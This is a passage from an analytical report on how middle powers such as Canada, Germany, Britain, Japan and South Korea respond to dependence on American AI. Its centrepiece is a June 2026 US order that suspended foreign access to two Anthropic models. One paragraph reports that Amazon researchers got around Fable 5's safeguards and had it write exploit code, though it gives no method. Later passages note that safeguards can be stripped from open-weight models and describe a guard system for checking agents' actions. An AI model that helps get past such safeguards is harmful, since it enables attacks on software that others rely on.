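The investment figures need the same caution. India's technology minister expected more than $200 billion within two years, while Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) reports pledges of over $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology companies. The two largest pledges Nolan lists come from Indian groups, $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani by 2035. If both spread their spending evenly, they would invest about $50 billion in the first two years,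 a quarter of what the minister expected. Some of the rest may come from Microsoft and other foreign companies, but Microsoft announced its $17.5 billion for India the year before the summit.

Hosting the summit also brought more attention to India's embarrassments. At the exhibition, a representative of an Indian university presented a robot dog as the university's own work, but people online recognised it as a Chinese product that anyone can buy. The organisers told the university to leave its stand.

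## Dependence on foreign models and the attempt to build at home

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios advised other countries to build their AI systems on American technology. Less than four months later, his government ordered an American company to stop every foreigner from using two of its newest models. The order lasted only 18 days and did little lasting damage, but it showed how quickly a middle power could lose access.

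### The export order of June 2026

In early April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company didn't offer it to the public. Anthropic first gave access to about 50 organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*.

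On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project. The company didn't name the countries, but Mint's *India gets access to Claude Mythos* cites a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. The recipients reportedly included Samsung, the memory chip maker SK Hynix, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, so a country's inclusion on the list did not give the whole country access.

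A week later Anthropic released two newer models that share one underlying system. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received the government's order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

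Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many less capable models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. The company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the government's evidence never became public in detail. If Anthropic is right, the order stopped foreigners from using the model for defence, while attackers could still find the same flaws with other models.

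British testers helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Their work gave Britain no say in whether its own people could use the model.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by the company's own figures, blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless requests. Anthropic promised US agencies expanded early access to future models and a share of its compute for testing, but its announcement contains no similar promise to any other government.

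### Who lost access, and for how long

Accounts of the episode differ partly because "Mythos" is the name of more than one model. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) write in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment article, that the US government cut off all foreign access to Mythos and Fable. Anthropic says the order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that some early users of the older Mythos Preview, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept access throughout, while ENISA was cut off.

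| User and model | Lost access | Regained access | Time without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some early users of Mythos Preview | Never | | None |
| About 100 American organisations, Mythos 5 | 12 June | From 26 June | About 14 days |
| The public in every country, Fable 5 | 12 June | From 1 July | About 19 days |
| Foreign Glasswing partners, Mythos 5 | 12 June | 1 July or later | At least 19 days |
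| The EU and its agency ENISA | By 19 June | By 10 September | About three months |

Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) gives the figure of 100 organisations. The government approved these organisations, which run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States, so they could regain access first. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its foreign partners. The next day it announced that access had been restored, but didn't say whether this included all of its foreign partners.

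The timing of the EU's access is the hardest to establish. On 1 June the European Commission confirmed only that Anthropic had offered ENISA access, and the two sides were still discussing terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. ENISA may therefore have lost the model soon after it began using it, or before it received it at all. The EU eventually got access, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026), published on 10 September.

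OpenAI faced a restriction at about the same time. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, says the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of approved partners, whereas Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that the government barred the model's public release. Either way, foreign customers had to wait. OpenAI complied but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

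The June order is evidence that the US government is willing to cut off its allies' access to AI models, but it is a poor test of how much a cut-off would hurt them. Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few businesses could have come to rely on it, and those that had could go back to an older model.

### How models, clouds, chips and law create dependence

A closed model runs on servers that its developer controls, so the developer can start refusing requests at any time. Many customers also use models indirectly, so a firm can depend on a model that nobody there chose. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a company's sales or coding software may call a restricted model through another product, or switch to the newest model automatically.

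The dependence extends beyond models to cloud services. Customers could also get Fable 5 from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but all three are American, so changing supplier would not have helped. Even a hospital that runs a freely downloaded model on servers rented from an American company needs that company's continued cooperation.

Chips give a country more time, because it can normally keep using the ones it has installed if relations with the United States turn bad. But it will need newer chips after a few years, and for those it depends on American designers (chiefly Nvidia), factories in Taiwan and US export licences.

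Export law can apply to people as well as places, so letting a German engineer in California use a controlled model may count as an export even though nothing leaves the state. The National Law Review calls the June order the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. An American-owned data centre in Frankfurt would not have protected the Germans who used it. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected them either, because the company had to obey the US government first.

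Britain learned in September that the White House can restrict access without issuing an order. After the institute regained access, Kanishka Narayan said that a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

### The European argument over a remedy

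The European Commission responded to the June order by demanding that emergency measures "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*. In July it published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity. According to Sevenard and Cook (2026) in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, the Commission concedes in the plan that the most advanced abilities come mainly from outside the EU and that access to them often depends on opaque processes. Sevenard and Cook think Europe has been much better at writing rules for AI than at building it.

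In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, European researchers agreed that the order was a warning but disagreed about how to respond. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run capable models of its own. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models such as Mythos. He thinks it should secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

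Röttger is probably right about the cost of competing. But both the US government and the developer would have to sign a contract, and a president could still suspend it by citing national security. Röttger would therefore have to rely mostly on his trade threats.

Rieck's plan has difficulties. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says that Mistral has "fallen far behind" in the past two years, and that Europe lacks the large data centres and the electricity that a new company would need. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, since a single one could fail or change its policy. Having several would make Europe more secure but would also split the money between them.

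Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy defines sovereignty more practically, as being able to use critical technology even during a geopolitical conflict. His definition does not require a country to make everything itself, so a government can start with the services it could not do without, such as hospital systems, and find a way to keep each of them running.

### The Carnegie Endowment's four scenarios

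Whether building at home makes sense also depends on how AI develops. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe possible futures with two variables, the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", which is the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives.

The paper specifies that in Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. The other three scenarios cover the remaining combinations, and their names make it fairly clear which is which. In those three rows, the strategy is the one the conditions seem to call for.

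| Scenario | Progress | Frontier premium | Sensible strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint World | Fast | Large | Control something the United States needs, to make a cut-off costly |
| Transform or Die | Fast | Small | Reorganise the economy and public services quickly around AI that everyone can get |
| Tiered Access | Slow | Large | Negotiate a place among the countries that get the best models |
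| Adopt for Advantage | Slow | Small | Use widely available models better than other countries do |

In Chokepoint World, one company or a small group builds models that others can't easily copy. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, and the leaders find ways to stop distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap with China grows. As models gain military uses, American security agencies press for tighter limits on who may have them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues see the June order as an early sign of such a system.

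They acknowledge that the two variables are not independent. If cheap models always trail the best ones by nine months, and progress doubles in speed, the best models gain twice as much ability in that time and the premium doubles too. Transform or Die therefore requires both rapid progress at the top and a shorter lag for the cheap models.

The premium also varies by task. Most firms lose little by using a cheap model to summarise documents. Anthropic estimated in June that within six to twelve months many other companies would have models as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. A country may therefore be in Adopt for Advantage when its civil servants draft letters and in Chokepoint World when its spies and hospital technicians look for weaknesses in a network.

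Phillips-Robins and colleagues think leverage over the supply chain is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. Where the right choice is unclear, they advise governments to gather information, keep their options open and insure themselves against the worst cases. They also warn against waiting for certainty, citing Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s. But Taiwan is a favourable example, since many other large government bets on technology failed and are largely forgotten.

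### Chatham House's four approaches

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) starts from what a country already has. It describes four approaches to sovereign AI, which it defines as the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. It does not expect any middle power to become independent. The paper appeared in February, and the June order is a first test of its advice.

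A country can specialise by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. Chatham House recommends concentrating on one or two areas and giving the state power to block foreign takeovers of important companies. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million, and Chatham House calls Britain's failure to keep the company a major strategic loss. But Google gave DeepMind money and compute for more than a decade, which a British owner might not have been able to match.

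Aligning means committing to the United States or China in exchange for access. The United Arab Emirates did this by joining the US Stargate programme of giant data centres as its first foreign partner, using its capital and energy to get good terms. Chatham House advises such countries to put in writing what would allow either side to suspend the arrangement, and to keep enough experts at home to be able to leave it. The June order covered every foreign national, so aligned countries were not exempt. The Emirates are not on Mint's list of countries that had gained access to Mythos ten days before the order.

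Countries can also share, by pooling money, rules and bargaining power as the EU does.

The last approach is to hedge by using several suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. Japan rents American compute, works with domestic firms such as SoftBank and pays for Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House suggests setting rules that make suppliers' systems compatible, keeping money in reserve and making agreements with substitute suppliers before anything goes wrong. Hedging takes skilled staff and may make every supplier suspicious.

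Hedging would have worked best in June for ordinary uses, since a company that could switch between models lost very little. It would not have helped a power company looking for flaws in its control software, because no other supplier offered a substitute for Mythos 5.

### What the national projects buy

South Korea has gone further than most middle powers in trying to make its own models. Its government supports several teams in a competition to build "sovereign" foundation models, large models that other firms can adapt. South Korean developers released eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the United States and 35 from China.

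The competition has also shown how hard it is to decide what counts as a domestic model. In January 2026 the ministry dropped the internet company Naver because its entry reused a component that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained. A ban on borrowed components makes sense if the aim is to learn to build every part, but reusing good open components is cheaper and often produces a better model sooner. The remaining teams still train on American-designed chips.

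Japan's project, Noetra, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. That could be enough to train a model that counts as "frontier" under California law, which sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second during training, a reasonable round number for a recent chip, together they would perform 2.75 × 10¹⁹ a second and reach the threshold after about 42 days of uninterrupted training. The model might still be well behind the best, because the leading developers can use more chips for longer and also have better data, more experienced staff and many failed experiments to learn from.

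The EU wants companies to build AI gigafactories, which are very large computing sites for training and running models, and has a tender for them worth about €30 billion (roughly $35 billion). That is just under 5 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Not all of their spending is for AI, but the EU will take years to spend its money.

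Britain's Sovereign AI Unit has up to £500 million, much too little to fund a frontier developer, so it makes more sense as an investor in young companies and specialised tools. These companies can use public compute, but the supercomputer in Bristol runs on 5,448 Nvidia chips, a fifth of the number planned for Noetra. If one of these start-ups becomes very successful, a foreign company may try to buy it, as Google did with DeepMind.

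The sums in the table use approximate exchange rates. The estimate for an allied frontier project comes from *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*.

| | US$ billion |
|---|---|
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit, maximum | 0.7 |
| Canada's investment in Cohere, maximum | 1.2 |
| Japan's support for domestic AI development over five years | 6 to 7 |
| The EU's gigafactory tender | 35 |
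| Leicht's estimate for frontier models built by a group of democracies, over four years | 500 |
| Capital spending forecast by the four American companies for 2026 | 720 to 740 |

Leicht estimates that a frontier programme would cost more than 70 times any of the national budgets and 14 times even the EU's. These projects are better judged by smaller aims, such as keeping public services running if access to foreign models is cut off, serving languages that American companies neglect and training engineers who understand how large models work.

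They also replace one dependence with another, because no European or Japanese company sells a comparable AI chip in large numbers and the money for sovereign compute goes largely to American suppliers. Sovereign compute still protects a government against a sudden order like June's, but not against a long dispute with the United States.

### Dutch lithography and Korean memory

Using existing leverage over suppliers costs less than building a frontier model. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC needs them to keep expanding production of the chips Nvidia designs. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to those chips.

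This leverage would take effect slowly, while the United States can cut off a model in an evening. If the Netherlands stopped ASML's exports in reply, the machines already in Taiwan would keep running for some time, and American AI companies might not run short of chips for many months. Cutting off exports of memory chips would work faster, because every new AI chip needs memory, but the American company Micron makes it too.

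Using a chokepoint also hurts its owner. ASML would lose its largest customers, and its machines contain American parts that the US government could withhold. South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. So far the Dutch government has mostly used its control over ASML as the United States wanted, by blocking sales of the company's most advanced machines to China.

Both countries were on the list for access to Mythos in early June, and Samsung and SK Hynix were among the reported recipients. Their position in the supply chain may have helped them get access, although Anthropic said it judged organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. That position did not get them an exception from the order ten days later.

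*How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a friendlier use of the same assets, in which middle powers would help the United States stay ahead of China in return for continued access to frontier AI. Guaranteeing that access is the hard part, according to the essay, since it is unclear what a country like Britain could do if the United States refused.

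The best way to use a chokepoint for safety may be to make small requests. The Dutch or Korean government could ask for early warning of dangerous models and quick reports when an AI agent breaks into a foreign system. This would put little burden on American companies, and no one would have to threaten the chip supply.

### Adopting foreign models quickly

Canada's strategy and many others assume that most of the gains from AI go to those who use it. A hospital that uses an American model well can benefit its patients this year, while a national model might take several years to build and still be worse. When progress is slow and good models are cheap, adopting them quickly is a better use of public money than building one.

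It also makes a future cut-off more harmful. After two years, a tax office may have dismissed staff, lost the old procedures and written its software around one company's model. A government can limit this danger by testing its most important services on a second model and keeping an older way of working available. Few officials will want to pay for a substitute they may never need, but it costs far less than training a new model.

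Customers also have some influence. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based on research at the Carnegie Endowment and Stanford, argues that America's lead gives it only a short and probably shrinking period to shape how AI spreads. If the US government cuts off foreign users too often, they will look for other suppliers before that period ends. This gives the government a commercial reason to be reliable, though in June it put national security first.

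### Open-weight models as insurance

A government can keep using an open-weight model if it is cut off from foreign AI services, and it can adapt the model to a local language. This gives countries that can't afford to train a model from scratch much of the protection of a national one, for the price of some servers and a few good engineers.

However, Hein warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep publishing their models. If they stopped while progress was fast, a country's copy would still be dependable but would soon be outdated. Many of the models now being published also come from China, whose government could restrict them as the American government restricted Fable 5.

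Open weights create a conflict between independence and safety, because attackers can download the same model and remove its safeguards. In June Anthropic warned that other companies might release models as capable as Mythos without protection against misuse. A hospital could use such a model to find weaknesses in its own systems, but a criminal anywhere could use it to find the same weaknesses. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this warning, but the danger is real. A country that relies on open models for its independence should spend some of the money it saves on fixing weaknesses in its public systems.

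### Whether a home developer helps with safety

A domestic AI company could strengthen a country's position on safety. The government could require access to a model during training, which Britain's institute can only request from American firms. Researchers could examine the model's parameters without a foreign company's permission, and staff could move between the company and the government's testers.

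But researchers can't use a model well below the frontier to study how the most dangerous abilities work, because it doesn't have them. They can still use it to study problems common to all large models, such as why safeguards fail in a less common language. A government could also use a good open-weight model for this, without owning an AI company.

A national champion can also make its government less willing to regulate. In November 2023, during the final talks on the EU AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for developers of foundation models and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. France and Germany were partly protecting their own companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, neither of which ever caught up with the American leaders. The Act included binding rules anyway. South Korea shows that a country can promote domestic models and still impose legal duties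 on developers, though its fines are tiny.

Canada has put money into both building AI at home and making it safe. Cohere may get C$1.6 billion, more than ten times the government's grant to the safety laboratory LawZero. Companies need more capital than research groups, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that Canada neglects safety. However, as an investor, the government now stands to lose money if it imposes costly rules on Cohere.

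LawZero may give Canada more influence over safety than Cohere will. Yoshua Bengio wants it to develop what he calls Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One intended use is to check AI agents' actions before they are carried out and block any that the system estimates are too likely to cause harm. If this works, developers in any country could adopt it, so Canada could influence safety without first winning a commercial race.

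It may not work, because the guard would have to understand the plans of agents that may be more capable than it is, and a developer in a hurry might not accept the delay. LawZero also needs advanced agents to test its ideas on. Cohere could provide some under Canadian law, which would be a good reason to fund the two together, but the best agents will probably still belong to American companies.

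## Coalitions among middle powers

In a speech at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to act together instead of continuing to compete for the great powers' favour. He argued that great powers had begun to use trade, finance and supply chains as weapons, and that a smaller country negotiating alone with one of them has to accept what it is offered (Carney 2026, *Davos 2026*).

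Carney devoted one sentence to cooperation on AI. He said Canada was working with like-minded democracies "to ensure that we won't ultimately be forced to choose between ...". A hegemon is a dominant state, and a hyperscaler is one of the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The two are hardly alternatives, because the largest hyperscalers are American or Chinese and have to obey their own governments. Carney was describing an aim and didn't claim that any country had reached it.

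He wanted "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different problems, rather than one permanent alliance. One example he gave was buyers' clubs for critical minerals. He also asked for institutions and agreements that "function as described", which is a fair test of what Canada has set up since.

### What members could pool

The cost of training a model is an obvious thing for countries to share, because it stays the same however many of them use the model. If five countries each need a model that costs $10 billion to build, they would spend $50 billion separately but only $10 billion together, or $2 billion each. The saving disappears if they need different models, for instance if one wants a model for factory robots and another wants one for its courts.

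Members can share compute too, but the country that hosts the data centre gets the jobs and physical control of the machines. Brookings complains that EU members still compete over where to put compute and whose company will lead. A shared laboratory would create a similar problem by recruiting talent from its members' own universities.

Federated training makes it easier for manufacturers to train a model on their combined industrial data. Each factory trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changes to the model, so the records never leave the plant. According to Brookings, this would let competing manufacturers cooperate.

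Governments could also buy AI together, divide the work of testing it, and bargain as a group for early access to new models. These options need much less new money, but they require governments to agree on what they want.

### The Canada-Germany alliance

Canada and Germany announced a Digital Alliance in December 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany deepen their collaboration on advanced technologies* (2025), its first product would be a joint declaration of intent that would encourage companies to sell and use AI in both countries. Evan Solomon, the Canadian AI minister, and Karsten Wildberger, his German counterpart, signed the declaration in Munich on 14 February 2026. The same day, they announced a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which they intended to open to other trusted countries.

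Canadian and German ministers signed a joint declaration of intent on AI, a form governments generally use when they don't want to create legal duties. The declaration covers secure compute, research, commercialisation and skills, and it names work with LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's safety laboratory, as a possible area of cooperation. The two governments only announced the Sovereign Technology Alliance itself. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) calls it a platform for "practical cooperation" but gives no budget, staff or rules for joining.

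In its June strategy, the Government of Canada expected members of the alliance to use common AI models, share digital infrastructure, raise capital and do research together. They would also take similar approaches to safety and set up shared standards and benchmarks for evaluating AI. With a shared standard, a company might not have to repeat its tests in each country, and a German hospital could rely on a Canadian result. But the strategy sets no date for the standards and doesn't name a body to write them.

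By November the Canadian and German governments had both announced investments in LawZero and support for Cohere, the Canadian developer, after its merger with Germany's Aleph Alpha. Goldman (2026), in *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers*, treated the deal in April as a sign that other countries were looking for alternatives to American and Chinese technology. The merger at least gives Ottawa and Berlin a reason to support one company instead of two rivals, but it doesn't by itself supply the compute the companies lacked.

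Solomon and Wildberger met again in Berlin at a German government summit that included a session on building the alliance. They discussed extending it and stressed common AI standards, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada’s international AI partnerships* (2026). The visit produced no new funding terms or deadlines, according to EconoTimes' *Solomon’s Berlin Meetings Put Canada-Germany AI Cooperation in Focus* (2026). After nine months, the alliance had two founders with a shared interest in a company and a laboratory, which is more than most such announcements produce but much less than the June strategy describes.

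### Canada's other partners

Norway comes closest to being a third member. Its digital minister met Solomon in New Delhi five days after the launch, and they "committed to exploring" Norway's participation. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) is tentative, using "explore" or "exploring" five times on a single page, including for work on frontier models with safety built in from the start.

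Canada, Australia and India have a separate technology partnership, which they were still "formalizing" in June, according to the Canadian strategy. It covers AI, quantum technology, trade missions and introductions between companies. The partnership is mostly trade promotion and doesn't list safety as one of its areas. Canada also works with the Australian AI Safety Institute on how to evaluate models, under a separate arrangement between the two countries.

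Middle powers' efforts to pool compute are furthest along with the EU. At the end of October, Canada said it would join EuroHPC, the programme through which European countries jointly pay for supercomputers and share time on them. McLauchlan (2026) reports in *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities* that this is part of a broader partnership with the European Commission. EuroHPC already has machines, staff and rules for allocating time, so Canada doesn't have to set these up from scratch.

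| Arrangement | Status | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Canada-Germany declaration of intent on AI | Signed, February 2026 | Compute, research, skills |
| Sovereign Technology Alliance | Announced, February 2026 | Models, infrastructure, purchasing, evaluation standards |
| Norway's participation in the alliance | Under exploration since February 2026 | Compute, adoption, research, safe frontier models |
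| Australia-Canada-India partnership | In preparation, June 2026 | AI, quantum technology, trade |
| Canada's entry into EuroHPC | Announced, October 2026 | Supercomputers |

The Canadian government says it signed 20 economic and defence partnerships in the year to June 2026, 11 of which cover AI. It wants a coalition of "aligned democracies", but its list of AI partners also includes Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Gulf states have capital that democracies may be reluctant to provide, but they are less obvious partners for common rules on matters such as police use of AI.

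### Modular sovereignty and joint procurement

Brookings offers the most detailed plan for an industrial coalition, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Members would keep control over the layers of AI that matter most to them and accept depending on other countries for the rest. They would share whatever needs scale, such as large training runs, compute, testing and some datasets. Each country would control its own applications and how it uses them.

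Brookings suggests that a coalition start with AI for hospitals, power grids, railways, ports and telecoms. Chinese companies are too strong in robotics for a coalition to beat them on price. But a regulator might refuse to allow a Chinese controller in a power station, however cheap it is, so a supplier governed by Japanese or German law could charge more.

Governments would create the market by committing a fixed share of their purchases in chosen categories for a set period and opening their tenders to each other's suppliers. The money for these purchases is already in public budgets. A company with a signed contract can borrow against the income before building the product. It also gets data from real use, which it needs to improve a machine that works in the physical world.

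EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and construction, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's GDP. Most of that goes to things like roads and hospital meals, but 0.5 per cent of it would be €10 billion a year, as much as the EU and its member states are together offering in one-time funding for AI gigafactories.

The plan requires governments to accept binding commitments, and none of the Canadian partnerships in the table appears to contain any. Trade rules are another obstacle, because a World Trade Organization agreement limits discrimination against foreign suppliers. Brookings wants governments to make full use of the agreement's security exceptions. In June 2026, the European Commission proposed a law that would let public bodies consider factors besides price when buying cloud and AI services, but Brookings doubts that the draft would change many decisions.

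Governments that buy AI jointly could promote safety by refusing to buy from any developer that doesn't share its test results or promptly report break-ins by its AI agents. Brookings mostly leaves this option aside. The governments could write the condition into their contracts without a new law, and an American company would have a commercial reason to agree. The condition would apply only to companies that want the contracts.

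Liu prefers smaller coalitions, each formed around one part of the supply chain. Her example is the use of light to carry data in advanced AI chips, where a French, an Israeli, an American and a Swedish company each specialise in different components. Each country needs the others, so none can easily threaten them. Such a chain makes cooperation more balanced, but because one of the four companies is American, the other countries still depend on the United States.

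### A laboratory like CERN or a company like Airbus

Supporters of a shared AI project often cite two European successes. Member states fund CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, in proportion to their national income, and their scientists get to use machines that no member would have built alone. Airbus combined aircraft makers from several countries and eventually overtook Boeing.

CERN works partly because its scientists publish what they find and it sells nothing, so its members have little reason to fight over profits. A laboratory that trained frontier models would produce something valuable and possibly dangerous, and its members would have to decide who could use the models and whether to publish their parameters. It would also cost far more than CERN, whose members pay a little over CHF 1 billion a year. Anton Leicht estimates that a democratic frontier programme would cost $500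 billion over four years, which is nearly a hundred times as much per year.

A laboratory modeled on CERN is better suited to safety research. Its members could publish methods for testing models or keeping control of AI agents without giving each other a competitive advantage, and its budget could be a small fraction of what a frontier developer spends. Like LawZero, the laboratory would still need access to very capable models.

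Brookings prefers Airbus as a guide for an industrial project and contrasts it with Gaia-X, a European attempt to build a federated cloud. Airbus had its own balance sheet, binding orders from customers and clear responsibility for delivering aircraft. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and nobody responsible for a product. After years of work, it had produced no rival to the American cloud companies. The Sovereign Technology Alliance so far looks more like Gaia-X, although Cohere could become the company it needs.

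Brookings proposes that a few governments and industrial firms pay for a first project around Noetra, Japan's programme for robotics models, and let others join later. Noetra plans a multimodal model for around the 2028 financial year and a robotics model for around 2030. Coalitions can take decades to catch up, as Airbus did, which began in 1970 and first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003. A slow AI coalition would keep having to start again, because a language model can be out of date within a year, whereas an aircraft stays in service for decades.

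### A threat to change suppliers

A group of countries could also bargain as customers by threatening to switch suppliers if an American supplier cut them off or imposed bad terms. This costs less than building a rival, but it works only if the supplier believes the threat.

Suppose a supplier starts charging a health service €20 million more a year, and switching to another model would cost €50 million in new software and training. The health service would need two and a half years to recover that cost, and the supplier knows it. If the health service had designed its software to work with several models, so that switching cost only €10 million, it would recover the cost in six months, and the supplier would have to be more careful about raising prices. A coalition could prepare for such price increases by requiring portable software and data in all its public contracts.

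The threat to take business away is weakest where dependence is most worrying. In June, for example, no other supplier had a substitute for Mythos 5. The threat also puts more pressure on a company than on a government that has ordered the company, on national security grounds, to stop serving foreigners.

Threatening to switch AI suppliers can conflict with safety. The cheapest substitute for a closed American model is often an open-weight Chinese one, whose safeguards users can remove. A coalition that claims to lead in AI safety would find it awkward to threaten to move its hospitals to such a model. The American supplier would know this, so the threat would be less credible.

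### An international halt to superintelligence

Researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to use their combined influence to press for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. In this debate, "superintelligence" means AI far more capable than people at almost everything, a narrower definition than the White House uses.

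The proposal assumes that companies may build such a system fairly soon, before anyone knows how to control it. It also assumes that middle powers lose however the race ends. If the winner loses control of its AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, it can dominate countries that have nothing comparable. Finally, the proposal assumes that middle powers together have enough economic and diplomatic weight to sway the United States and China, and that inspectors could detect a country that broke the agreement.

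The claim about middle powers' interests is the most persuasive. A country with no frontier developer gives up little by supporting a halt, and it would share in the harm if the race went wrong. It is much less clear how these countries would get the superpowers to agree. In the 1990s Canada led a successful campaign for a treaty against anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. The treaty still did good because its members destroyed their own mines. A halt to superintelligence without the United States and China would prevent very little, because they are the two countries that might build it.

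The campaign could be useful even if it doesn't get its full treaty. Treaty inspectors would need ways to count chips and detect large training runs, and middle powers could fund research on those methods now. The methods would then be ready if a serious accident made the United States and China more willing to negotiate.

### Why a member might leave

A coalition's benefits come slowly, while a superpower can offer benefits immediately. In the example of the $10 billion model, suppose each of the five members values access at $3 billion and so gains $1 billion after paying its $2 billion share. The United States then offers one member terms worth $2 billion if it leaves, and it accepts. The remaining four now pay $2.5 billion each and gain only $0.5 billion. If a second member leaves, the other three would have to pay about $3.3 billion each for access they value at $3 billion, so the project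 collapses after the United States has won over only two of the five members.

Members could prevent this by paying in full at the start. A country that has already spent its $2 billion would do better to stay, because leaving would mean giving up a model worth $3 billion for an offer worth $2 billion. Brookings similarly proposes that countries get access to shared compute, models and tenders only while they contribute. They could still work with American or Chinese companies as long as they didn't divert shared assets or endanger the coalition's security. Large decisions would need a supermajority, so that one government couldn't block them.

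These rules reduce the temptation but can't remove it, especially for countries that depend on American troops. Joining the American-led Pax Silica has so far been the easier choice. The EU joined in June 2026, although France at first objected, and Washington's wish for exclusive loyalty could make a separate coalition even harder. But the June export order applied to everyone, including close allies. A government that expects more such orders should value whatever Washington offers it for leaving less highly.

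### Different interests

Nine months after Carney's speech, the response was "distinctly patchy", according to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*. Brazil, India and South Africa were unsure why Canada should lead. Many poorer countries had never trusted the order whose end Carney regretted. Even close allies disagreed in public. Prospect's *Rupture?* (2026) contrasted Carney's view that the world order was breaking with the view of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, who was visiting China that week. A Lowy Institute article discusses whether rich middle powers will accept the trade bargains needed to reduce their dependence on the United States and China, and cites the EU's internal quarrel over its agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur.

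Middle powers also put pressure on each other. Liu notes that in 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which then built up its own suppliers. Brookings would put both countries at the centre of its proposed coalition, but acknowledges that they still distrust each other over technology.

Supporters reply that the differences are a strength. The EU has a large economy, Canada has energy, Australia and Brazil have natural resources, and Britain has a financial centre. Together such countries could rival the influence of the United States and China, according to Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance*. But these strengths give the coalition combined influence only if members will use them for each other. Canadian oil, for example, would help Japan get access to an AI model only if Canada would risk its oil sales on Japan's behalf.

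Carney's variable geometry is a better answer, because each coalition needs only the countries that agree on a particular issue. Hindustan Times' *This moment in history & role of middle powers* argues that such a diverse group probably has few interests in common, but can work together more easily on trade, investment and setting standards than on military security, because the two superpowers dominate those fields less. The superpowers also have less control over standards for AI testing than over the supply of AI chips.

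### Small sums and American retaliation

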